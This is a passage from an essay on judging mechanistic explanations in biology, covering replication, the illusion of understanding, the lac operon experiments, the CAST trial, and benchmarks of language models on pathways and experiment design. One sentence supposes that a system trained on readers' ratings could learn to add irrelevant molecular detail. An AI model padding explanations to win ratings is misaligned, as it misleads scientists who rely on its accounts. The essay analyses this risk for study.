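These figures look much better than the other two projects', but the results varied widely between claims. When later papers alone were enough to judge a claim clearly, they supported it about 95% of the time. That rate is probably too high, because researchers often don't publish a failure to confirm someone else's work. Of the 45 previously untested claims that were tested in the laboratory, 38 failed. The group had picked 31 of the 45 because they looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. It had picked the other 14 because they were easy to test, and seven of them failed.

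Fourteen claims are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a link from a single paper has a chance of being right closer to 50% than to 90%. If five links in a ten-link chain each have a 95% chance of being right and the other five each have a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 2% chance. Before accepting a link, a user should therefore check whether a second laboratory has tested it, preferably by another method.

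The 31 failures are also encouraging because they suggest that knowledgeable readers can spot weak claims by reading them. The evidence isn't fully independent, since the same group chose the claims and judged the results, and Lemaitre was a co-author of 44 of the 400 papers. The Brazilian project provides a cleaner test, in which seventy researchers read summaries of the experiments and predicted which would replicate. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the evidence in the replications, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

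### Why a readable story is weak evidence

Readers are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants lowered their ratings after trying to write step-by-step explanations of four of these things. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms by more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found this overconfidence, called the illusion of explanatory depth, in children and in experts.

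*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts work. Biologists could easily make the same mistake. Someone who regularly uses IPTG to switch on a gene may feel they understand the lac operon until they have to explain how a cell without permease would respond to lactose.

Answers from AI could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they trust its source.

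Irrelevant detail also makes explanations more attractive. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked 322 people to judge explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. Greater length and the presence of neuroscience each separately made explanations more satisfying. By 2016 several independent laboratories had replicated the effect of irrelevant neuroscience.

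In 2016 Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor extended the work to other sciences and found that people generally preferred explanations with reductive detail, meaning detail about smaller parts or more fundamental processes. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) gives the example of a biology explanation that mentions chemistry. According to Penn Almanac's *People prefer reductive explanations*, readers still rated good explanations above bad ones, but irrelevant detail raised the ratings of both.

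These experiments measured how satisfied people were, mostly with short explanations outside their own work, so they don't show how often a molecular biologist would accept a false mechanism. But they do show that satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation, particularly a mechanistic one, which nearly always refers to smaller parts. A system that learned from readers' ratings could learn to add molecular detail whether or not it improved the explanation.

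A better test is to put the explanation away, write down what it predicts for a particular mutant or drug, and then check the prediction against the account. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends two more formal versions for scientists. They can preregister their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data, and they can turn the explanation into a formal model. Writing the lac operon as on-off rules, for example, showed that basal expression was missing.

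### Giving an AI system nothing to explain

Language models write fluently about almost any list of genes, so a user needs to check what they produce when there is no mechanism to find. The user can do this by submitting random or shuffled data with exactly the same instructions as the real data. For example, the user can replace a list of genes with genes drawn at random, or shuffle the treatment labels in a comparison of treated and untreated cells. The instructions must allow the system to answer that it found nothing, because otherwise it is likely to invent a mechanism.

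Hu and colleagues ran an early version of this test on five language models. They took 100 sets of genes that share a function according to the Gene Ontology. For each set, they made one version with half the genes replaced at random and another with all of them replaced. The models had to name the common function, explain their reasoning and give a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was 0, they were to answer "System of unrelated proteins".

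GPT-4 declined to name a function for 87% of the random gene sets, and had medium or high confidence in the names it gave 98% of the real ones. It also tended to be less confident about the half-random sets. Google's Gemini Pro and Mistral's Mixtral were often confident about random sets. The standard statistical comparison with known gene functions found nothing significant in 85% of the random sets, but usually still found a function for the half-random ones.

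GPT-4 named 13% of the random sets, which could cause more trouble than it seems. If only 100 of 1,000 gene lists from an experiment had a common function, GPT-4 would, at the same rates, name 98 of those and 117 of the other 900. More than half of its names would then be for lists with no common function.

All five models are now old, and a current system may do much better or worse, so users should run the test on the system they intend to use. They also need enough trials. If a system declines to explain any of 20 shuffled datasets, its true rate of false explanations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 datasets and the same result, the limit falls to 3%.

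A system can pass and still explain poorly, because it may recognise a familiar group of genes from its training data, and a name such as "DNA damage response" doesn't describe a mechanism. A more direct test of a mechanistic explanation is to keep the genes but reverse the direction of every change. If the system returns the same account, with the same activations and inhibitions, it probably didn't use the directions. MechHypoBench's control, which uses hypotheses from other tasks, doesn't show whether an agent would decline to explain data with no underlying mechanism.

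GeneAgent (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a checking step to GPT-4 to try to reduce false statements. The system proposes a name and an explanation for a gene set, splits them into claims, and looks up the genes in 18 biological databases. It labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, then revises its answer.

On 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent's names were closer to the accepted ones than GPT-4's, though usually not by much. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average similarity was 0.689 for GPT-4 and 0.705 for GeneAgent on the 1,000 sets from the Gene Ontology, and 0.708 and 0.761 on 50 sets from a study of cancer proteins. All these sets had a known function, so the comparison doesn't show how often GeneAgent would give a name to a random set of genes.

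### What a second model can catch

Checking every link by hand takes a long time, so a scientist might have another model do it. GeneAgent checks claims against database entries that it retrieves, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of its verdicts on 132 claims. The reviewers judged whether each verdict followed from the retrieved entries, so a verdict they accepted could still rest on an incomplete or mistaken entry.

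Wang and colleagues describe two typical errors. GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases didn't contain the relevant knowledge, and sometimes accepted a wrong one because it had consulted an unsuitable database. The first error is a particular problem for a scientist AI, because a new mechanism will by definition be missing from the databases. The judge should therefore be able to answer "no evidence either way" instead of having to accept or refute the mechanism.

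A judge that can read the sources is most useful for catching errors visible in the text. It can catch that a paper studied mice when the explanation is about humans, that a sentence reports inhibition when the arrow shows activation, or that a path skips a step. It can't tell from the paper that a reagent was contaminated. Suppose 20 of 100 links are wrong, ten because a program misread the paper and ten because the paper itself is wrong. If the judge removes nine of the misread links and nothing else, 11 of the remaining 91 links are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 20% to 12%.

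Wang and colleagues warn that using the same model to write and evaluate an explanation can lead to overconfidence, because the model may not check its first answer critically enough. As with INDRA's reading programs, a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two models that were trained on the same papers will share many of them. Separating claims from facts in the training data might reduce this problem, but only if the system can identify which claims are false.

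The wording of the task probably matters as well. A judge asked whether an explanation is good could favour length and molecular detail, as human readers do. A safer method is to give the judge one link from the explanation and one source at a time, and ask whether the source supports the link, in which species, and whether the effect was direct.

The judge also needs a control test. A user can take an account that experts have checked, reverse a few signs, swap some citations and change a species, then count how many planted errors the judge finds and how many correct links it rejects. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so a judge that misses many of them isn't ready to check a new explanation.

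## Testing a mechanism by experiment

Reading alone can't show whether an organism works as described, though a careful reader can catch a misread paper or a missing step. An account that passes every check on paper may still be only a "how-possibly" account, which describes how the organism could work. Experiments are needed to turn it into a "how-actually" account, and the result is usually approximate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "how-actually-enough" because the accuracy needed varies with the task. An account that is good enough for choosing a protein as a drug target may be too rough for designing the drug.

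### Remove, stimulate, watch, rebuild

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* backs away when touched lightly on the head. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses this response as an example of a mechanism that biologists know from start to finish. Touch-sensitive neurons called ALM signal to other neurons, which drive the muscles. Biologists have tested the role of the ALM neurons in several ways.

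Researchers can test whether a mechanism depends on a part by removing that part. If they kill the touch neurons at the front of a worm with a laser, the worm no longer responds to a light touch there. The response would also disappear without muscles, so removal shows that a part is necessary but not what it does. The worm can still crawl backwards without these neurons, which suggests that they sense the touch rather than produce the movement.

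Another way to test the neurons' role is to stimulate them. Researchers have given the neurons a light-sensitive channel so that a flash of blue light activates them. The worm then reacts as if something had touched it. This shows that the neurons can trigger the response, but not that they normally do.

A biologist can also trigger the whole process and watch one part of it. When something touches the worm's head, calcium rises in the ALM neurons, a sign that they are active. This alone is weak evidence, since a neuron might respond to touch without contributing to the movement.

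The most demanding test is to rebuild the process from purified parts. In 2005 Takao Kondo's laboratory mixed the three cyanobacterial clock proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, with ATP in a test tube. KaiC gained and lost phosphate in a roughly daily cycle, with no genes or cells present. KaiC from mutants with unusually short or long clock cycles also cycled faster or slower in the tube. The basic rhythm therefore needs nothing else from the cell, although the experiment doesn't explain how the rhythm controls the cell's genes.

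### Mutual manipulability

Craver's mutual manipulability criterion, from 2007, says when experiments like these are enough to show that something belongs to a mechanism. Let *S* be the whole system and *ψ* what it does, and let *X* be a candidate part and *φ* what that part does. The activity *φ* of *X* is a component of the mechanism for *ψ* if

1. *X* is part of *S*;
2. some change to *φ* changes *ψ*; and
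3. some change to *ψ* changes *φ*.

The experimenter's changes must be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense, meaning they affect the outcome only through the thing changed. They must also work under the conditions the requested explanation is about.

In the lac operon, the repressor's binding to the operator meets all three conditions. Destroying the repressor switches the genes on, and switching the genes on with lactose takes the repressor off the operator. The enzyme transacetylase fails the second condition. The cell makes more of it when given lactose, but can use lactose without it. The cell's energy supply meets the second condition but fails the third. In the 1940s Jacques Monod found that dinitrophenol, a poison that cuts ATP production, completely stops *E. coli* from adapting to lactose. But switching on the operon with an artificial inducer barely changes the energy supply,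 so most people would call that supply a background condition.

The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so something that fails the test may still be a component. Craver discusses relevant parts that don't meet it. Critics object that the first condition assumes we already know what lies inside the mechanism. Franklin-Hall's example of a quarter of a neuron also shows that unhelpful parts can pass the test.

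The objection that has caused the most trouble is to the word "change", because Woodward's interventions test for causes, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. Saying a whole sentence, for example, doesn't cause someone to say its first half. If the neuron's firing is part of the worm's response, neither can cause the other. Nobody can change the whole response without changing some of its parts at the same moment, either, so an intervention on the whole is never ideal. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) describes the resulting conflict between Woodward's theory, Craver's criterion and the arguments against causation between levels.

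Craver and colleagues accept much of this and reinterpret the experiments. In one experiment, someone touches the worm's head (the input), which causes the neuron to fire. In another, someone activates or silences the neuron and observes the worm's movement (the output). Both are ordinary tests of cause and effect between separate events, and neither intervenes on the worm's whole response. If the neuron undergoes the same kind of change in both, it lies causally between the input and the output, which makes it a component. Requiring the same kind of change excludes experiments that drive the neuron far harder than any touch would.

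Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that this version keeps the spirit of the original while removing its confusions. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that it avoids incoherence only by replacing the relation between part and whole with a causal chain. That description seems fair, but a biologist loses little by the change. The same experiments still provide the evidence, and the causal chain makes it clearer that they need to include an input, a part and an output.

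### The 1959 lac experiment

These experiments test whether a part belongs to a mechanism. But biologists often have two complete mechanisms that both fit the data, as they did for the lac system in the 1950s.

Normal *E. coli* makes large amounts of beta-galactosidase only when an inducer is present, but some mutants, called constitutive, make it all the time. The mutation was in a gene called *i* (now *lacI*), which was separate from *z* (now *lacZ*), the gene for the enzyme. Two mechanisms could explain why normal cells needed an inducer and mutants didn't. The mutant *i* gene might have led the cell to make its own inducer, or the normal *i* gene might have made a repressor that could diffuse through the cell, and the mutant had lost it.

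Monod favoured the internal inducer and hoped to show that all enzymes had inducers. He recalls in his Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (Monod, 1965), that this led him to misread evidence for repression. He had found that tryptophan stops bacteria from making the enzyme that produces tryptophan, and he thought it did so by counteracting an internal inducer.

To decide between the two ideas, Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Monod needed a normal and a mutant *i* gene in the same cell, so they mated bacteria. A male bacterium injects its chromosome into a female, but the rest of the cells' contents don't mix. The males had normal *i* and *z* genes, and the females had a constitutive *i* gene and a broken *z* gene. Without an inducer, the males made hardly any enzyme because their *i* gene was normal, and the females made none because their *z* gene was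 broken. Any substantial production had to come from females that had received the male genes. The females were also resistant to streptomycin and to a virus called T6, while the males were sensitive to both. According to Memorial University's *PAJAMO Experiment*, this let the researchers measure enzyme production in the females alone.

| Situation | If mutants make an inducer | If normal cells make a repressor |
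|---|---|---|
| Minutes after the genes enter, no inducer added | Enzyme production starts | Enzyme production starts |
| An hour or two later, no inducer added | Production continues | Production stops |
| An hour or two later, inducer added | Production continues | Production continues |
| Reverse mating, with mutant *i* and broken *z* entering a normal female | Production starts | No production |

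Enzyme production began within minutes at the full rate. Without an added inducer, it stopped after about an hour, as repressor built up from the newly arrived *i* gene. With an inducer, it continued, so the cells hadn't run out of food or lost the *z* gene. The reverse mating produced no enzyme. These results fitted a repressor and contradicted a simple internal inducer.

Both ideas predicted the same result for the first half hour, so a shorter experiment could not have distinguished between them and might have seemed to confirm the one Monod favoured. Monod also credits the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed at a seminar in Paris that inducers work by blocking a repressor. By then the group had its first results but wasn't sure how to interpret them.

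Production also began surprisingly quickly. Most biologists thought that a gene had to build up stable structures in the cell before it could make much protein. In a later experiment, Monica Riley destroyed the *z* gene by radioactive decay after it had entered the female cell, and the cell could no longer make the enzyme. So the gene had to be acting through something short-lived, which turned out to be messenger RNA.

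### Finding what the repressor acts on

A repressor must act on something, and a mutation in its target should also make a cell constitutive. In his Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (Jacob, 1965), Jacob compares the two kinds of mutation to faults in a house with two doors. Each door has a radio receiver, and two transmitters nearby send a signal that keeps both doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if a receiver breaks, its own door opens while the other stays shut.

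Mated cells carried two copies of the lac genes only briefly, so Jacob's group made bacteria with a permanent second copy on a small extra piece of DNA. They collected constitutive mutants and tested the mutations in these bacteria. The mutants fell into the two groups expected from the comparison.

| Genes on one DNA molecule | Genes on the other | Enzyme without inducer? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken repressor gene, working enzyme gene | Normal repressor gene, broken enzyme gene | No |
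| Damaged operator, working enzyme gene | Normal operator, broken enzyme gene | Yes |
| Damaged operator, broken enzyme gene | Normal operator, working enzyme gene | No |

Both cells with a damaged operator have working repressor genes. They differ only in whether the damaged operator is on the same DNA molecule as the working enzyme gene. An operator therefore controls only the genes attached to it, as one would expect of a receiver.

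This located the target next to the lac genes but didn't identify what the repressor binds. As Jacob notes, mutations in the operator or the *i* gene changed the production of all three lac proteins in the same proportion, so control had to act on something the three genes shared. That could have been the DNA or a single messenger RNA copied from it.

The repressor account also predicted a kind of mutant nobody had yet seen. If the repressor binds both the inducer and the operator, some mutation should stop it from binding the inducer but still let it bind the operator. The cell would then be unable to switch on the genes the operator controls, even with a normal *i* gene on another DNA molecule. Monod and colleagues found two such mutants, and Suzanne Bourgeois later found about 20 more.

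In 1965 the repressor was still known only by its effects. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it in 1966, and in 1967 they showed that it binds lac DNA and that the inducer releases it from the DNA. In 1971 Benoit de Crombrugghe and colleagues reproduced the control of transcription in a test tube, using lac DNA, RNA polymerase, the activator with cyclic AMP, the repressor and an inducer. Getting from the mating experiment to a system rebuilt from known parts had taken about 12 years.

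The general rule is to write down what each rival mechanism predicts, including when it should happen, and choose an experiment for which the predictions differ. Often a small change to an existing experiment is enough. For example, Henry Vogel and Bernard Davis found that a mutant made a certain enzyme when it grew on acetylornithine but not when it grew on arginine. They concluded that acetylornithine induced the enzyme. Monod pointed out that arginine might be repressing it instead, and that growing the cells on both would decide the matter. The cells would make the enzyme if acetylornithine induced it, but not if arginine repressed it. When grown on both, they made no enzyme, as repression predicts.

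Ruling out one mechanism doesn't prove that its rival is right everywhere. Jacob's lecture presents repressors as the general way *E. coli* controls its genes. But in 1965 Ellis Englesberg and colleagues reported evidence that the arabinose genes need an activator, and the lac operon turned out to have one too.

### How a good test can mislead

Removing a part may have little effect because another part does the same job. The lac operon's two extra operators went unnoticed for this reason. Yeast can grow in a rich medium after losing any one of about four-fifths of its genes, but this doesn't mean those genes do nothing. Removing two parts at once can reveal a backup, but yeast's 6,000 genes form about 18 million pairs, so a biologist usually needs a reason to suspect a particular pair.

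An intervention may act on something other than its target. Several laboratories had concluded that breast cancer cells need a protein called MELK, partly because a drug that blocks it kills them. In 2017 Ann Lin, Christopher Giuliano and colleagues deleted the gene for MELK, and the cells grew normally. The drug still killed cells that had no MELK, so it must have been acting on something else.

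Cells and organisms can compensate for a loss over time. In zebrafish, temporarily blocking the gene *egfl7* causes severe defects in blood vessels, but most fish with a permanent mutation in the gene look normal. The blocking agent might have been toxic, or the mutants might have compensated. In 2015 Andrea Rossi and colleagues gave the agent to mutant fish. If the agent was toxic, these fish should have developed defects too, but if they had compensated for the mutation, they should have developed few. The mutants were much less affected than normal fish, and related genes had become more active in them.

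The zebrafish and MELK experiments both apply the intervention to an organism or cell that lacks its target. If the effect persists, something other than the target is responsible. It's also useful to restore the missing part and check that the original behaviour returns.

A result may hold only in the type of cell it came from. The drug vemurafenib blocks a mutant form of the protein BRAF. It shrank tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the mutation, but in only one of 21 colorectal cancer patients with the same mutation. In 2012 Anirudh Prahallad and colleagues found a likely reason. In colon cancer cells, blocking BRAF activates another protein, EGFR, which keeps the cells growing. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR.

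### A radio and a microprocessor

Even if each individual experiment succeeded, biologists' usual methods might not reveal how a complex system works. One way to find out is to try the methods on a system people already understand.

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) describes a thought experiment in which biologists buy a large supply of identical radios, catalogue the parts by shape and colour, and damage the parts to see what goes wrong. They would find parts that the radio can't play without, but they probably couldn't repair a radio whose parts looked intact but were out of tune. Lazebnik used this analogy to argue that biologists need a standard, quantitative way to describe how parts are connected, as engineers have.

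In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran an actual test on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, which included all 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They could record from or remove any transistor, which neuroscientists can't do with every cell in a brain.

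Removing any one of 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves up to 385 whose loss affected some games but not others. These transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is specific to that game. Other standard analyses gave similarly mixed results.

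| Analysis | What it found | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | None of the five examples shown controls brightness directly |
| Check whether past activity in one region helps predict another (Granger causality) | Registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | Each affects the other |
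| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real, but don't explain how it computes |

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but fell far short of the explanation engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. They already had all the data, so collecting more wouldn't have helped.

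"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also lists reasons for caution. A brain isn't a processor, and its parts may be more specialised than a processor's. The recordings covered only the chip starting each game, with nobody playing. Removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum.

*Neuroscience needs behavior* cites the result to support its doubt that examining the hardware is the best way to work out the processes behind behaviour. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* instead suggests that one could understand the chip by working out what each module does and then how the modules connect. It adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

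Jonas and Kording's study is good evidence against collecting data first and hoping a mechanism will emerge. It is weaker evidence against experiments in general, because they deliberately applied the methods without a hypothesis about how the chip works. Pardee and his colleagues had far less data, but they studied one function, could switch it on with a chemical, and had two specific hypotheses to compare.

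### A plausible mechanism that cost lives

Even a well-supported mechanism can predict the wrong outcome. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives, and prescribed them widely.

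The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried one of three drugs, and only the 1,727 whose extra beats it suppressed were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. Although the drugs had suppressed extra beats in every patient the trial compared, more patients died on two of them, encainide and flecainide, than on placebo, so the researchers stopped giving those two.

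The final results for these two drugs, after an average of ten months, were as follows.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) also reports these totals, which are 8.3% and 3.5% of patients, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with the remaining drug, moricizine, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

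The extra beats may have been a marker of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, or they may cause some deaths while the drugs cause more by another route. All three drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart, which could let it circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. CAST couldn't distinguish these possibilities, and its researchers said they didn't know how the drugs caused the extra deaths. The sign reasoning was valid for one path, but a patient experiences the total effect of every path, including those nobody has drawn.

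### Does medicine need both kinds of evidence?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine typically requires both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the discovery that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers. Patients with ulcers tended to have the bacterium, but researchers also had to explain how any bacterium could survive in stomach acid.

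CAST supports half of the Russo-Williamson thesis, that a mechanism alone is not enough to show that a treatment works, since doctors had a mechanism but no good evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. Few people dispute that half. The other half, that a well-run trial also needs support from a mechanism, is contested. Evidence-based medicine usually ranks randomised trials well above evidence about mechanisms, and the philosopher Jeremy Howick argued in 2011 that strong comparative studies can be enough. Surgeons have used ether and other general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still disagree about exactly how they work.

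Both sides also cite Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because they knew of no mechanism that could explain it. Their rejection fits the thesis as a description of what doctors demand, but critics reply that they should have believed him. That reply is strong because women died as a result of the doctors' disbelief.

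Whether the thesis holds, and how much it requires, depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. If it means knowing the parts and what they do, anaesthesia is a counterexample. If it means only having reason to think that some mechanism exists, a good trial is enough, and the thesis requires almost nothing more. Later versions of the thesis also distinguish what the evidence is about from the method that produced it, since a trial can provide evidence about a mechanism and a laboratory experiment can show that something makes a difference.

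The thesis is more convincing as advice than as a strict requirement. Evidence about mechanisms matters most when nobody can run a trial, as with a suspected poison, or when a trial result has to be applied to different patients. The melanoma trials gave excellent evidence about vemurafenib in melanoma but were a poor guide to its effect in colorectal cancer. The discovery about EGFR explained why the drug failed there and suggested blocking both BRAF and EGFR. In a trial published in 2019, colorectal patients with the BRAF mutation who received drugs against both proteins lived a median of 8.4 months, compared with 5.4 months on standard treatment.

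## How well current AI systems explain by mechanism

The EGFR discovery depended on a single link between two proteins. An AI system that explains by mechanism has to get many such links right and join them into an account of the outcome. BIOME-Bench, which Wei and colleagues released in December 2025, tests language models on both tasks with 80 KEGG pathways each for humans, mice and rats.

### Naming the link between two molecules

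The benchmark has 11,578 questions about single links. Each question gives a pathway, two molecules, their states (such as "mutated" or "overexpressed") and the biological conditions. The model must choose the relation between the molecules from a fixed list that includes "activates", "inhibits", "regulates" and "leads to".

Of the ten models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 did best, with 55.4% correct, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did worst, with 41.8%. The smaller Qwen3-14B scored 47.4%, eight points below the best. All ten models are about a year old or more, so current ones may well do better. But models of very different sizes scored similarly, so the low scores may be partly due to the answer key.

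More than half of the wrong answers were "leads to", "activates" or "inhibits". When the answer key had only "regulates", the models often gave a direction, answering "activates" 3,626 times and "inhibits" 2,783 times. This breaks the rule "don't know, don't write", but some of these answers may be right about the biology, because an abstract can use "regulates" even when biologists know that one protein activates the other.

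The models also confused direct regulation with an effect further along the pathway. They answered "activates" or "inhibits" 4,747 times when the correct answer was "leads to", and made the opposite mistake 2,968 times. This confusion is harder to excuse because it can lead to wrong predictions about drugs, as with the fly receptor 18-wheeler.

### Explaining a list of changes

In each of the other 1,347 tasks, the AI system gets a description of a pathway and a list of molecules, some with their states, and has to write an explanation. One task concerns osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. Its list includes a drug that blocks the enzyme SGK1, the protein STAT3 without its phosphate, and reduced expression of the gene MYCL. In the reference answer, the drug stops SGK1 from attaching phosphate to STAT3. With the phosphate attached, STAT3 raises MYCL, and MYCL switches on the gene for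 CTSK, an enzyme that digests bone.

The same list describes transcription of CTSK as "promoted", although it should fall when the drug is present. The states seem to come from different sentences of the paper's abstract rather than from one experiment. A biologist with real data would have a consistent set of changes to explain, so the task is less realistic than it looks.

Qwen3-32B, acting as judge, compared each answer with the reference and gave it separate marks out of five for covering the outcome, causal reasoning, factual accuracy and avoiding unsupported claims. Wei and colleagues also measured how many of the reference's relations appeared in the answer, and how similar the two texts were. The table shows six of the ten models. The last column gives the average of these six measures and two more for the questions about single links.

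| Model | Links named correctly | Covers the outcome | Causal reasoning | Reference relations included | Average (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1-Base-671B | 54.7% | 4.02 | 4.48 | 44.5% | 73.6 |
| Intern-S1-235B | 54.2% | 3.96 | 4.28 | 44.5% | 73.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 55.4% | 3.81 | 4.69 | 39.7% | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 3.68 | 4.58 | 37.5% | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.3% | 3.60 | 4.57 | 41.1% | 69.7 |
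| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 3.00 | 3.26 | 45.4% | 63.2 |

The top two models had extra training on scientific material. Most answers were plausible and contained few false statements. Their typical fault was leaving out processes or outcomes that the reference included, and every model's answers contained fewer than half of the reference's relations.

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues gave it paraphrases of the reference answers, which averaged 4.89, and versions with key molecules or relations swapped, which averaged 2.82. The judge's scores therefore reflect errors, but the corrupted versions still got 3.17 for causal reasoning, almost as much as Qwen3-32B's real answers, so a score of about three is little evidence of correct causal reasoning.

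Each reference also comes from a single abstract, from which a language model extracted the mechanism. Two members of the project checked 50 of these extractions against the abstracts and found no errors. The check shows that the references are faithful to the papers, but many published claims are wrong, so a correct answer would lose marks if it differed from the paper.

### Planning experiments that tell mechanisms apart

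An AI system's explanation is easier to trust if the system can also propose an experiment that might refute it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), a benchmark from November, tested this ability on 200 simulated chemical reactions in which a catalyst turns one substance into another. The reactions aren't biological, although enzymes are catalysts too.

Each reaction follows one of 20 known mechanisms, and the agent has five experiments to help find out which. For each experiment, it chooses the starting amounts of substrate, product and catalyst. Software then simulates noisy measurements at six times, fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far, and reports how well each one fits. The agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits best at the end. Because the software does the fitting, success depends on how informative the agent's experiments were.

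Suppose a reaction slows down sooner than expected. The product may be blocking the catalyst, or the catalyst may be breaking down. Adding product at the start will distinguish the two, which repeating the reaction from the same starting point won't do very well. If the product divides the rate by 1 + *P*/*K*, where *P* is its concentration and *K* a constant, then starting with *P* = *K* halves the initial rate. If the catalyst is breaking down instead, the reaction still starts at its full rate.

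Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten agents. It beat a method that spread the experiments evenly over the possible conditions and another that chose each experiment by a statistical search based on earlier results. But a program that simulated possible experiments under all 20 mechanisms before choosing one did better than any agent. When a mechanism is precise enough to simulate, a scientist AI should probably choose experiments by simulating them, not rely on reasoning in words.

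Kuroki and colleagues also had two language models score 1,200 records of the agents' reasoning. Weaker agents could often tell which mechanisms were still plausible and how they differed. They were worse at choosing an experiment to distinguish them and at predicting what each mechanism would produce. Two independent chemists scored 60 of the records, and their scores supported the finding about prediction more clearly than the finding about choosing experiments.

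The weaker agents therefore struggled to work out what each rival mechanism predicted, the step that had made the 1959 lac experiment decisive. They also had an advantage over Monod and the agents in MechHypoBench, because their list of mechanisms always included the right one.

### Mechanisms that AI proposed and laboratories tested

Machines have proposed and tested biological hypotheses since the 2000s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that stored what biologists knew about yeast as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between hypotheses, and ran them. In 2009 King's group reported that Adam had identified genes for enzymes that biologists knew only by their activity, and people confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. Newer systems built on language models cover far more of biology, but people ran the laboratory experiments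 in the following cases.

#### Borrowed tails

Google's Co-Scientist generates many hypotheses, compares them in a tournament and revises the better ones. Its best-known result concerns capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), stretches of bacterial DNA that can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance. Nobody knew how cf-PICIs had spread to so many species. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, using its tail to attach to a cell and inject DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, the shell that holds the DNA, but no tail.

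He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) showed in the laboratory that these capsids pick up tails from phages of unrelated species, which lets them inject their DNA into new hosts. Before publishing the result, the researchers put the question to Co-Scientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's top hypothesis after two days was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with the tails of diverse phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a test on a question that had taken years to answer by experiment.

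Much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 Alqurainy and colleagues, from the same group, published a paper whose title says that these islands steal phage tails to spread. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given Co-Scientist this paper. At the time, they thought an island could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The AI suggested that islands could also take tails from a wider range of phages. This was a useful inference, and the system couldn't have copied it from the unpublished results. But one success doesn't tell us how often such hypotheses are right.

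#### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

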